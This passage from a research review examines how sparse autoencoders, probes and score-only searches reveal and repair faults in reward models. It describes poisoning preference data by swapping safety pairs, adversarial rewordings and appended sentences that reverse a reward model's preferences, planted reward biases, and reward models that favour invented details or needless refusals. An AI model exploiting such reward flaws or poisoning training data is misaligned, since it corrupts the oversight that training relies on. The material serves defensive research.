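The larger dictionary has the lower L1 penalty, and it no longer shows how much of the reward comes from length. A company that wants to know whether its reward model favours long answers would do better with the small dictionary here, while someone looking for a rare fault might need the large one. Leask and colleagues call the choice of size subjective and recommend trying several sizes for each task.

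### When a description fits the examples but not the feature

Researchers usually name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. These texts show what the feature responds to but not what it misses. If the ten strongest examples are all insults, "insults" is a natural name, even if the feature stays off for most other insults.

Absorption can cause this. If a dictionary has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, sparsity favours using only the algebra feature on an algebra problem. The mathematics feature then tends not to activate on algebra problems, and its strongest examples don't reveal this.

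Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how large such gaps are. They define sensitivity as the probability that a feature is active on texts similar to its known examples, and they estimate it in three steps:

1. Collect 15 short passages on which the feature is active.
2. Show them to GPT-4.1-mini, without any description, and have it write ten similar passages.
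3. Count how many of the new passages activate the feature.

They applied this to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but of 1,347 features whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages, and 23 to at most a fifth.

Human judges checked whether the generated passages that failed to activate a feature were poor imitations of its real examples. They compared failed and genuine passages with the examples, without knowing which kind they were seeing, and rated 79% of the failed passages and 83% of the genuine ones indistinguishable from the examples. Poor imitation therefore does not seem to explain the failures.

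Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Those averages may be too high, because the researchers excluded rare features and features that needed a longer context, which removed 79% of the sample for the largest dictionaries. The method also compares a feature with its own examples, not with its written name. In early trials, adding automated descriptions to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the descriptions were too general.

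In a reward model, low sensitivity would distort estimates of how much a concept affects the score. Suppose the model subtracts 2 points for every insult, but the "insult" feature is active on only a fifth of them. Removing the feature would restore an average of 0.4 points per insult, and a researcher could conclude that insults have little effect on the score, even though other features account for the rest of the penalty.

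A description can also score well when the network hasn't learned the concept it describes. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few of the features were stable, but many descriptions still scored well. A feature can respond reliably to a word because the word is in the input, whether or not the network has learned to use it.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, rates selected examples alone as weak evidence for a label. The evidence is moderate if the label predicts activity on unseen texts, both positive and negative. Strong evidence requires testing the label on hard negatives, which are texts that nearly fit it, and showing that it doesn't fit similar features equally well. By this standard, most of the labels researchers have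 given to directions in reward models rest on weak evidence.

### Good reasoning or a finished answer?

If two properties nearly always occur together, an accurate description of when a feature is active may still name the wrong one. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its own results.

To find features for good reasoning, researchers started with a public collection of solutions that a language model had written during reinforcement learning, each with a reward between −1 and 3. They selected 1,000 solutions with a reward of at least 2 as "good" and 1,000 with a reward of at most 0.5 as "bad", then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for these texts. They used the rewards to select the texts but not in the training loss.

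With all the features, the good and bad solutions did not separate. Their silhouette score, which is near 0 for overlapping groups and near 1 for distinct ones, was 0.005. The researchers then kept only the features that individually distinguished the groups and projected them into a low-dimensional map, which raised the score to 0.79. The higher score does not show that these features represent reasoning, because the researchers chose them for separating these same texts. Picking the best of 100 PCA heads on the test set would create a similar problem.

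They also tried to tell good solutions from bad ones without looking at any activations.

| Information available to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Word patterns in the full text | 0.84 |
| The same, without digits or answer formatting | 0.83 |
| Length, whether the reasoning section was closed, whether there was a boxed final answer | 0.70 |
| Length alone | 0.60 |

The median length was 1,211 words for good solutions and 453 for bad ones. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones, so guessing whether a solution was good from the box alone would be right 65% of the time. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly track whether the solution is complete. An autoencoder that other researchers had trained on ordinary text did not separate good solutions from bad ones.

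The controls show that the separation need not involve reasoning, but they are less convincing about completeness. The 0.70 has an uncertainty of ±0.20. Removing the formatting cues barely affected the text classifier, so the groups must also differ in their other words. Some of that difference could come from the type of problem, and some even from the quality of the reasoning. The results also come from single runs.

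A better test would separate the two properties.

| Solution | A feature for sound reasoning | A feature for completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and finished | High | High |
| Flawed and unfinished | Low | Low |
| Sound but cut off | High | Low |
| Flawed but finished | Low | High |

Only the third and fourth rows can distinguish the explanations, and examples of both are easy to get. Deleting the end of a good solution produces an example of the third. The researchers already had plenty of examples of the fourth, since about 690 of their bad solutions contained a boxed answer. They could have compared these with good solutions of similar length.

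Although the activations came from a language model, the same confound could easily arise in a reward model. Finished answers are usually better, so a reward model can learn to reward signs of completion. A direction for those signs would then correlate with almost any measure of quality. Using one language model to write all the contrasting texts can introduce a similar confound, as the directions for repetition showed.

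### Using attribute labels as a yardstick

Researchers can also use labelled data to check what a reward model represents. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, introduced MRMBench, which uses labels from two existing datasets to cover harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each quality, they freeze the reward model and train a linear classifier on its final activation, using roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses. The easy version has two classes, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version adds a class in between.

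One of the best models, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, averages 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one, compared with 75.2% and 62.0% for the baseline built on the same Llama model. The largest gain on the easy version is for harmlessness (90.9% versus 80.4%). The paper doesn't make clear how much preference training the baseline had received, so we can't be confident that preference training caused these gains.

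Some of the other scores look suspicious. Five reward models score exactly 90.9% on complexity, three score exactly 82.2% on verbosity, and two score exactly 54.5% on harmlessness. Their classifiers most likely gave every response the more common label, in which case a model can score 90.9% on complexity without any information about complexity. A small Gemma model with all three of these scores averages 74.4%, higher than the Llama 3 8B baseline's 71.8%. MRMBench would be easier to interpret if it listed the score for always choosing the most common label.

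Even a high score shows only that the activation contains the information. The reward may not depend on that information, as with the direction for "more helpful and shorter" in the toy model. A harmlessness probe might also detect only that the prompt is about bombs, not whether the response is harmful.

Huo and colleagues connect probe scores to behaviour. They trained ten reward models on two Llama networks, with 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs, and used each to train a policy. For every quality, the correlation between the probe score and the policy's win rate was above 0.8. This makes MRMBench a useful predictor, but more data and a larger network could improve both probe scores and win rates without one causing the other.

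The researchers also propose a method for finding which qualities a particular reward relies on. They group labelled activations into clusters and measure how close a response's activations are to each one. If they are close to the harmlessness clusters, for instance, the researchers take this as a sign that the reward relies on harmlessness. But the distance doesn't involve the reward head, so it can't measure what the reward relies on. It may instead measure how familiar a response is, which would explain why discarding responses far from every cluster helped in reinforcement learning. The win rate was 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when the researchers discarded responses at random.

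To show that the reward relies on a quality, researchers would still need to run the text-editing test described earlier while holding the position along the probe's direction fixed.

### Autoencoder features against supervised probes

If someone already knows which concept to look for and has labels for it, a probe is usually the better tool. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations made from known features, so results can be checked against the right answers. Probes trained on labels for the 4,096 most common features had an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. This gap comes from working without labels, and it exists even when the activations really do consist of separate features.

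Results on language models depend more on what autoencoder features are compared with. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, one study found that classifiers built on these features beat classifiers that read only the last token's activation. Another study, by Kantamneni and colleagues, let the ordinary classifiers read all the tokens, and much of the autoencoder's apparent advantage disappeared. For controlling the language of a model's output, an average difference between activations scored 84.5 and a version restricted to autoencoder features scored 42.3, though the two used different layers.

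*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders whose dictionary vectors stayed frozen at random values came close to fully trained ones, both at classifying texts with a few features and at editing a model's behaviour. In SparseRM, random directions also came close to the selected ones. Success at a task is therefore poor evidence that the dictionary vectors match the right concepts.

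There is at least one counterexample from reward models. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, a classifier detected misleading changes to a response better from autoencoder features than from raw activations. The autoencoder computes its features from those same activations, so it can't have added information, but it may have arranged the information in a form that a small network could learn from more easily. The classifier had a hidden layer, so this wasn't a comparison with a simple linear probe.

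*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe could predict errors in the estimated direction of a particle (AUC 0.925), although no single autoencoder feature passed the tests for this property. So the absence of a feature doesn't mean that the network lacks the information. But the autoencoder did find separate features for two kinds of detector activity that PCA had merged into one component.

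### Who chooses the names?

Unsupervised discovery can be useful even if probes are better at detecting labelled concepts, because a probe can find only what someone has thought to label. Nobody would have put "Thank you. No problem!" on a list of 19 objectives, and few people would have collected labels to find out whether LMArena voters punish appropriate refusals. Researchers found both problems by looking through features. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that a reusable set of features can help with exploration even where probes predict better.

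The argument against a match is that the method produces only a vector and some texts, and an interpreter then supplies the concept. The random seed and dictionary size affect which vectors the method finds. The examples shown to the interpreter affect the name, and several names may fit them equally well. For example, "insults", "anger" and "second-person criticism" could all describe the same ten texts. GPT-5 gave one of BNRM's factors a name that contradicted the factor's effect on the reward.

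Both arguments seem right, and they apply to different stages. Discovery is a good way to generate hypotheses, including the name given to each direction. Testing a direction on new texts can rule out many names. For example, "anger" is the wrong name for a direction that responds to calm insults but not to angry compliments. These tests can't settle how finely to divide the concepts, because that depends on what the interpreter wants to know.

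Checking a feature's name also requires human labels. To test whether a feature responds to insults, someone has to judge which texts are insults. But making a few hundred judgements about one suspicious feature is still far less work than rating thousands of responses on every quality that might matter.

### Would people endorse the concept?

A direction could pass all the earlier tests and still represent something that nobody wants a reward model to reward. For example, conceding that the user is right considerably raised the score that the GPT-J reward model gave a response. This finding would be more worrying if the feature turned out to be stable and accurately described.

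Researchers have done the least work on this claim. Neither the annotators' explanations nor the expert ratings in Movva and colleagues' study concerned whether a property *should* affect a reward. Benchmark labels don't cover this either. For example, MRMBench's labels record whether a response is succinct or verbose, but not which would have been better for the person who asked.

People's choices are an unreliable guide to what they care about. Some of the LMArena voters who penalised refusals might still say that an assistant should refuse harmful requests. A direct test would be to show people matched responses that differ in one property, tell them how many points the reward model adds or subtracts for that property, and ask whether the model should do so. Researchers would need to include people affected by the policy's behaviour as well as those who write prompts, and to repeat the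 question after participants had seen what a policy trained on that reward does.

The answers would probably depend on context. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the example of features for a text's language, which help make a model answer in French but hinder a search for documents with the same meaning in any language. In a reward model, people might endorse a direction for confidence when the response is correct and reject it when the response is a guess, and a single fixed weight on that direction can't satisfy both judgements.

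## Can these methods find and repair faults in a reward model?

These methods can find and repair some faults in a reward model, but most successful repairs start from a fault researchers already know. Sparse autoencoders have worked best at identifying the preference pairs that matter for safety and at detecting artificial changes to a response. Language models that read only the responses and their scores have done at least as well at finding faults nobody suspects, though no study has tested the two approaches on the same faults.

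### Corrupting and cleaning preference data

Shi and colleagues used autoencoder features to find the preference pairs that teach a reward model about safety. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related pairs, then trained an autoencoder on each model's activations. Their method, SAFER, has four further steps:

1. For each feature, add up its strength over all the chosen responses (h⁺) and over all the rejected ones (h⁻).
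2. Compute the contrast s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C). The constant C keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores.
3. Show GPT-4o texts that activate the features with the largest contrasts, and have it rate each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. Shi and colleagues kept 32 features with a rating of 5.
4. Give each pair a safety score. It is high if the chosen response activates the "safe" features more, and the "unsafe" ones less, than the rejected response does.

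The method therefore needs a language model to judge each feature, as well as preference labels, which come from datasets that are mostly about safety. On 500 random features, human raters gave the same rating as GPT-4o more than 80% of the time.

To test the scores, Shi and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the highest-scoring pairs and trained a new reward model. The table shows the smaller model's accuracy on two parts of RewardBench after they swapped 5% of the pairs, selected in different ways.

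| How they selected the pairs | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No pairs swapped | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| At random | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| By the gap between the two rewards | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| By GPT-4o-mini's scores for the pairs | 91.9% | 76.8% |
| By SAFER's scores | 71.8% | 91.3% |

SAFER lowered the safety score the most and did not lower the chat score. Swapping 0.5% of the pairs, about 500, lowered safety to 83.1%. With the larger model, swapping 5% lowered safety from 94.9% to 75.1% and left chat at 90.5%. This is good evidence that the features identify pairs that matter specifically for safety.

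Cleaning the data helped much less. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% in the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in the larger one. The safety part of RewardBench has 740 examples, so the smaller model's gain is 14 more correct answers. When Shi and colleagues changed the layer, the dictionary size or another setting and again removed 4%, safety accuracy ranged from 91.8% to 93.9%. The benefit of cleaning is therefore uncertain, although a model that starts at 92% has little room to improve.

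A correctly labelled pair can also get a low score. In one pair, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story. The chosen response gives writing advice, and the rejected one refuses to help harm the environment. The label is clearly right, but the pair gets a negative score on a feature for avoiding harmful stereotypes because the refusal activates it more strongly. Removing pairs like this could teach a reward model to favour needless refusals.

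Shi and colleagues also ran a small causal test in which they multiplied one safety feature's strength by five. This raised the scores of the chosen responses by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 chat pairs. The feature affects the reward, at least in this small sample, and is nearly inactive in ordinary conversation.

### Small changes that reverse a preference

A reward model can also fail by changing its preference when the wording of the responses changes but their meaning doesn't. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* tests for this on pairs of responses that a reward model judges correctly. In one test, a language model rewords the parts of each response that most affect the score. In another, the researchers add a closing sentence that warns readers about the better response or vouches for the worse one. On Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, rewording reversed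 41% of the correct choices made by Skywork-Llama, a leading reward model with 8 billion parameters, and the added sentences reversed 36%.

The researchers then trained small classifiers to distinguish the altered pairs from the originals, using either autoencoder features or raw activations as input. These are the results for Skywork-Llama, where guessing would give about 50%.

| Change | Test data | Raw activations | Autoencoder features |
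|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Harmlessness | 50.9% | 94.6% |
| Added phrase | Harmlessness | 68.9% | 93.9% |
| Rewording | TruthfulQA | 68.1% | 85.3% |
| Added phrase | TruthfulQA | 98.1% | 100.0% |

Autoencoder features make a large difference for rewordings but hardly any for added phrases on TruthfulQA, where raw activations are already enough.

Part of the gap may come from the order of the calculations. Both classifiers receive averages over all the tokens in a response, but the autoencoder processes each token before the averaging. If two tokens have readings of +1 and −1 along some direction, the raw average is 0, the same as if both readings were 0. The autoencoder sets negative readings to zero, so a feature for that direction has strengths of 1 and 0, which average 0.5. The features can therefore keep information that is lost when the raw activations are averaged. A classifier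 that read the raw activations token by token would be a fairer comparison.

The detector also relied partly on traits specific to how the researchers had made the changes. When Claude wrote the rewordings instead of GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5%. With a new set of added phrases, it fell from 93.9% to 83.1%. The detector still ranked altered pairs above unaltered ones fairly well in both cases (AUC 0.90 and 0.98), so adjusting its threshold would probably recover some of the lost accuracy, but that would require examples of the new kind of change. Because the detector compares two responses, it could screen preference data but couldn't directly check the single responses a policy produces during training.

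### Repairs and their costs

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* tests two repairs. The first suppresses the 200 features whose average strength rises most when the researchers alter the responses. The second leaves the network unchanged and adds a learned correction to the reward, calculated as a weighted sum of the normalised features. The researchers train this correction to restore the right preference on altered pairs and to stay near zero on unaltered ones. Both repairs therefore require examples known to be altered. The next table gives the results for Skywork-Llama on the harmlessness data.

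| Repair | Change | Reversed preferences restored | Correct preferences kept | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0% | 100% | 87.0 |
| Suppressing features | Rewording | 29.5% | 85.8% | 81.4 |
| Suppressing features | Added phrase | 25.2% | 83.9% | 81.3 |
| Learned correction | Rewording | 20.5% | 93.8% | 87.1 |
| Learned correction | Added phrase | 81.3% | 96.1% | 86.4 |

The learned correction works well for added phrases, restoring 68.7% of reversed preferences even when the phrases were new. Neither repair works well against rewording. The researchers attribute this to rewording affecting many features that also carry legitimate meaning.

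A repair is worthwhile only if the fault is common enough. The correction for rewording restores 20.5% of reversed preferences but overturns 6.2% of correct ones. It therefore fixes more preferences than it breaks only if rewording reverses more than 23% of the pairs that the model originally judged correctly. For added phrases, the threshold is just under 5%. This calculation leaves out pairs that the model originally got wrong, some of which the correction may fix by accident.

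Suppressing features reduces accuracy more. Most of Skywork-Llama's drop on RewardBench 2 occurred outside safety, and its accuracy on precise instruction following fell from 61.2% to 40.0%. The overall score of a smaller Skywork model built on Qwen fell from 83.0 to 59.6. Suppressing the features may not explain all of these drops, because the procedure also replaces the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction. These autoencoders were trained only on Anthropic's dialogues, so they may reconstruct activations for other tasks badly. Adding the reconstruction error back before running the later layers would show how much of the drop it causes.

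The learned correction also works without an autoencoder, though less well. On the poisoned reward model discussed earlier, a correction fitted to raw activations restored 74.9% of the preferences reversed by added phrases, compared with 92.0% for one fitted to the autoencoder's features.

### Editing the reward head

Another way to repair a reward model is to change w_r and leave the rest of the network as it is. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, start with a list of attributes such as length and confidence. They train an encoder with one coordinate for each attribute, using measurements such as word counts and rewrites that change one attribute at a time. For each attribute, they then find the direction C along which activations vary with that coordinate, and edit the head:

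w_new = w_r − λ [(w_r · C) / (C · C)] C

With λ = 1, this removes the head's entire component along C. In the toy reward model, where w_r = (1.0, 0.5), removing the length direction (0, 1) gives (1.0, 0), as intended. But if helpful responses in the data also tend to be long, C might be (0.8, 0.6), a mixture of helpfulness and length. Removing that direction gives (0.12, −0.16), which eliminates nearly all of the reward for helpfulness. Liu and colleagues limit such damage by choosing λ so that accuracy on held-out preference pairs falls by no more than a fixed amount.

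Learning the edits requires preference labels, a list of attributes, and data for each attribute, so the method repairs faults that someone already suspects. It can then select which attributes to correct for a new dataset without preference labels. Across five reward models, combining several edits raised average accuracy by 8.3 points on the hard part of RM-Bench and by 18.0 points on a set of chatbot comparisons in which style conflicts with the preferred answer. The combined edits also did better than two methods that retrain the reward model. The worse response has the more appealing style in these tests, so a model that penalised style too much could also do well on them. More reassuringly, policies trained with an edited reward model became less wordy and flattering, while an independent language model rated their overall quality about the same.

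*HARVE* (2026) removes several directions from the head at once. It finds them from a small set of matched pairs, each with a good response and one that exploits a weakness in the reward model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, also use a small amount of labelled data, but they distinguish faults that a linear edit can fix from those it cannot. They found that five strong reward models still had biases related to length, flattery and overconfidence. They also discovered biases toward the styles of particular language models and biases related to the order of answers.

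### Is it enough to read high-scoring responses?

When Riggs and Brinkmann published their study of the GPT-J reward model, a reader asked whether it improved on what developers already do. A developer can read high-scoring responses, notice that many are long or say "thank you", and then lengthen another response or add "thank you" to it to see if its score rises. Such simple inspection had already revealed strong biases, including the one toward length.

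Riggs replied that features can help researchers form hypotheses and isolate an effect. For example, someone who shortens a response to test for length bias might also remove its final punctuation, and the features would show this. He thought autoencoders could work better than simple inspection if one started from a response with an undeservedly high score and looked for the features that set it apart from an ordinary one. But he hadn't tested this, and he didn't expect much from his current method for finding faults across a large dataset without a hypothesis.

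The point about isolating effects is the stronger part of the reply. It applies even when the hypothesis comes from somewhere else, though it relies on the dictionary having a feature for whatever else changed. How useful features are for suggesting hypotheses is harder to judge. Once someone thinks of adding "Thank you. No problem!" to an answer, they can find the fault from the score alone. The feature may have helped Riggs think of it, but nobody knows whether a careful reader would have had the same idea without it.

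### Searching with scores alone

Several methods automate simple inspection and need no access to activations. The most exhaustive, used by Christian, scores every possible one-token answer and so requires no hypothesis. There are about 128,000 such tokens in Llama 3 models and 256,000 in Gemma models. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, one Llama-based reward model gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score in its vocabulary. Christian suggests that the model learned to penalise words for minority groups because they appear disproportionately in rejected responses.

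The same search found that common words tend to score higher than rare ones. When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, this held in eight of the ten models even after Christian controlled for how positive or negative the words were. Checking every possible answer becomes impractical as answers get longer. A Llama 3 model already has about 16 billion possible two-token answers, so Christian used a guided search for longer answers, which can miss things. Many faults, such as rewarding a false quotation, can't appear in a single token.

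*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses a language model to read full sampled responses with their rewards and suggest attributes that might raise the reward. Other language models then rewrite responses to add or remove each attribute. An attribute counts as a bias if adding it raises the reward but makes a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, favor the response less. The method keeps the most promising attributes, generates variations on them and repeats the test.

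The search, run on a Skywork reward model that was then at the top of RewardBench 2, produced 17 candidate biases, and 10 of them held up on new prompts. The strangest was that the reward model gave higher scores to responses with three spaces between words when the question was about politics. A typo in one sampled response had led the language model to suggest that typos raised the score. In fact, typos lowered it, as did repeated words, but a later variation, extra spacing, raised it.

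A more serious fault was that the reward model favored invented details in answers to questions about made-up events. The search had found that attributing a quotation to an official raised the reward, so the researchers tested invented details more generally. Adding plausible but false details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, although the judge preferred those versions only 16% of the time. A policy trained on this reward could learn to invent evidence.

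To estimate what the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted known biases by adding a bonus to the reward whenever a response had some attribute, such as a bulleted list. The language model often suggested the right attribute even when they added a lot of random noise to the rewards. It did worse when almost all or almost none of the sampled responses had the attribute, much as methods that search preference pairs do. Generating variations partly solves this problem, as the example of the triple spaces shows.

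In *RewardExplainer*, He and colleagues found that GPT-4o's explanations often failed when tested by editing the responses, and they then trained a better explainer. They used explanations that passed both editing tests as good examples and ones that didn't as bad examples. For one reward model, the share of explanations that passed both tests rose from 35.6% with GPT-4o to 48.4% with a trained model of only 4 billion parameters, though more than half still failed at least one test.

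He and colleagues then used explanations of 50 response pairs to identify six possible biases in a Mistral-based reward model. These included padding, formal wording, repeating the user's details and adding numerical confidence levels. To repair a reward model, they added these features to rejected responses, checked that the chosen response was still better, and trained the model on the new pairs.

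Training a Llama-based reward model called FsfairX on the targeted pairs raised its accuracy on a test of reward hacking from 70.2% to 77.8%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.8%, so about 60% of the improvement didn't depend on knowing the biases. On a second test of bias, ordinary data accounted for only about a third of the improvement.

Calling these patterns faults also requires judgement. For example, a confidence level is useful if the evidence supports it but misleading if the model made it up. In *RewardExplainer*, language models helped decide which patterns had little to do with quality. In the search for biases in Skywork, Claude judged the patterns first and the researchers checked the final list.

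### No test on the same faults

No study has directly compared how well autoencoders and searches based only on scores find the same unknown faults. Wang et al. looked for undesirable autoencoder features that raise the reward. They write that these first experiments were less fruitful than their language-model search, but they give no figures and still consider the approach viable. He et al. compared their explainer with GPT-4o and with a method that edits predefined attributes, but not with an autoencoder.

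The closest numerical comparison, by Shi and colleagues, favours activations, since swapping the pairs SAFER selected damaged safety far more than swapping those GPT-4o-mini selected. But the task was to find pairs relevant to a quality the researchers had named in advance, not to discover an unknown fault. SAFER also used GPT-4o, a stronger model than the GPT-4o-mini that scored the pairs directly. A better prompt or a stronger model for the direct scoring might have narrowed the gap.

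A fair test would plant several faults in one reward model, such as a bonus for a phrase, a penalty for a topic and a reversal triggered by a rare word. Two teams could then search for the faults with the same sample of responses and the same budget, but only one team would have access to activations. The rare word would be particularly useful if it never appeared in the sample, because a language model reading the responses would be unlikely to suggest it. An autoencoder might already have a feature for the word from its own training text, and the researchers could test that feature's effect on the reward without first finding a response that contained the word.
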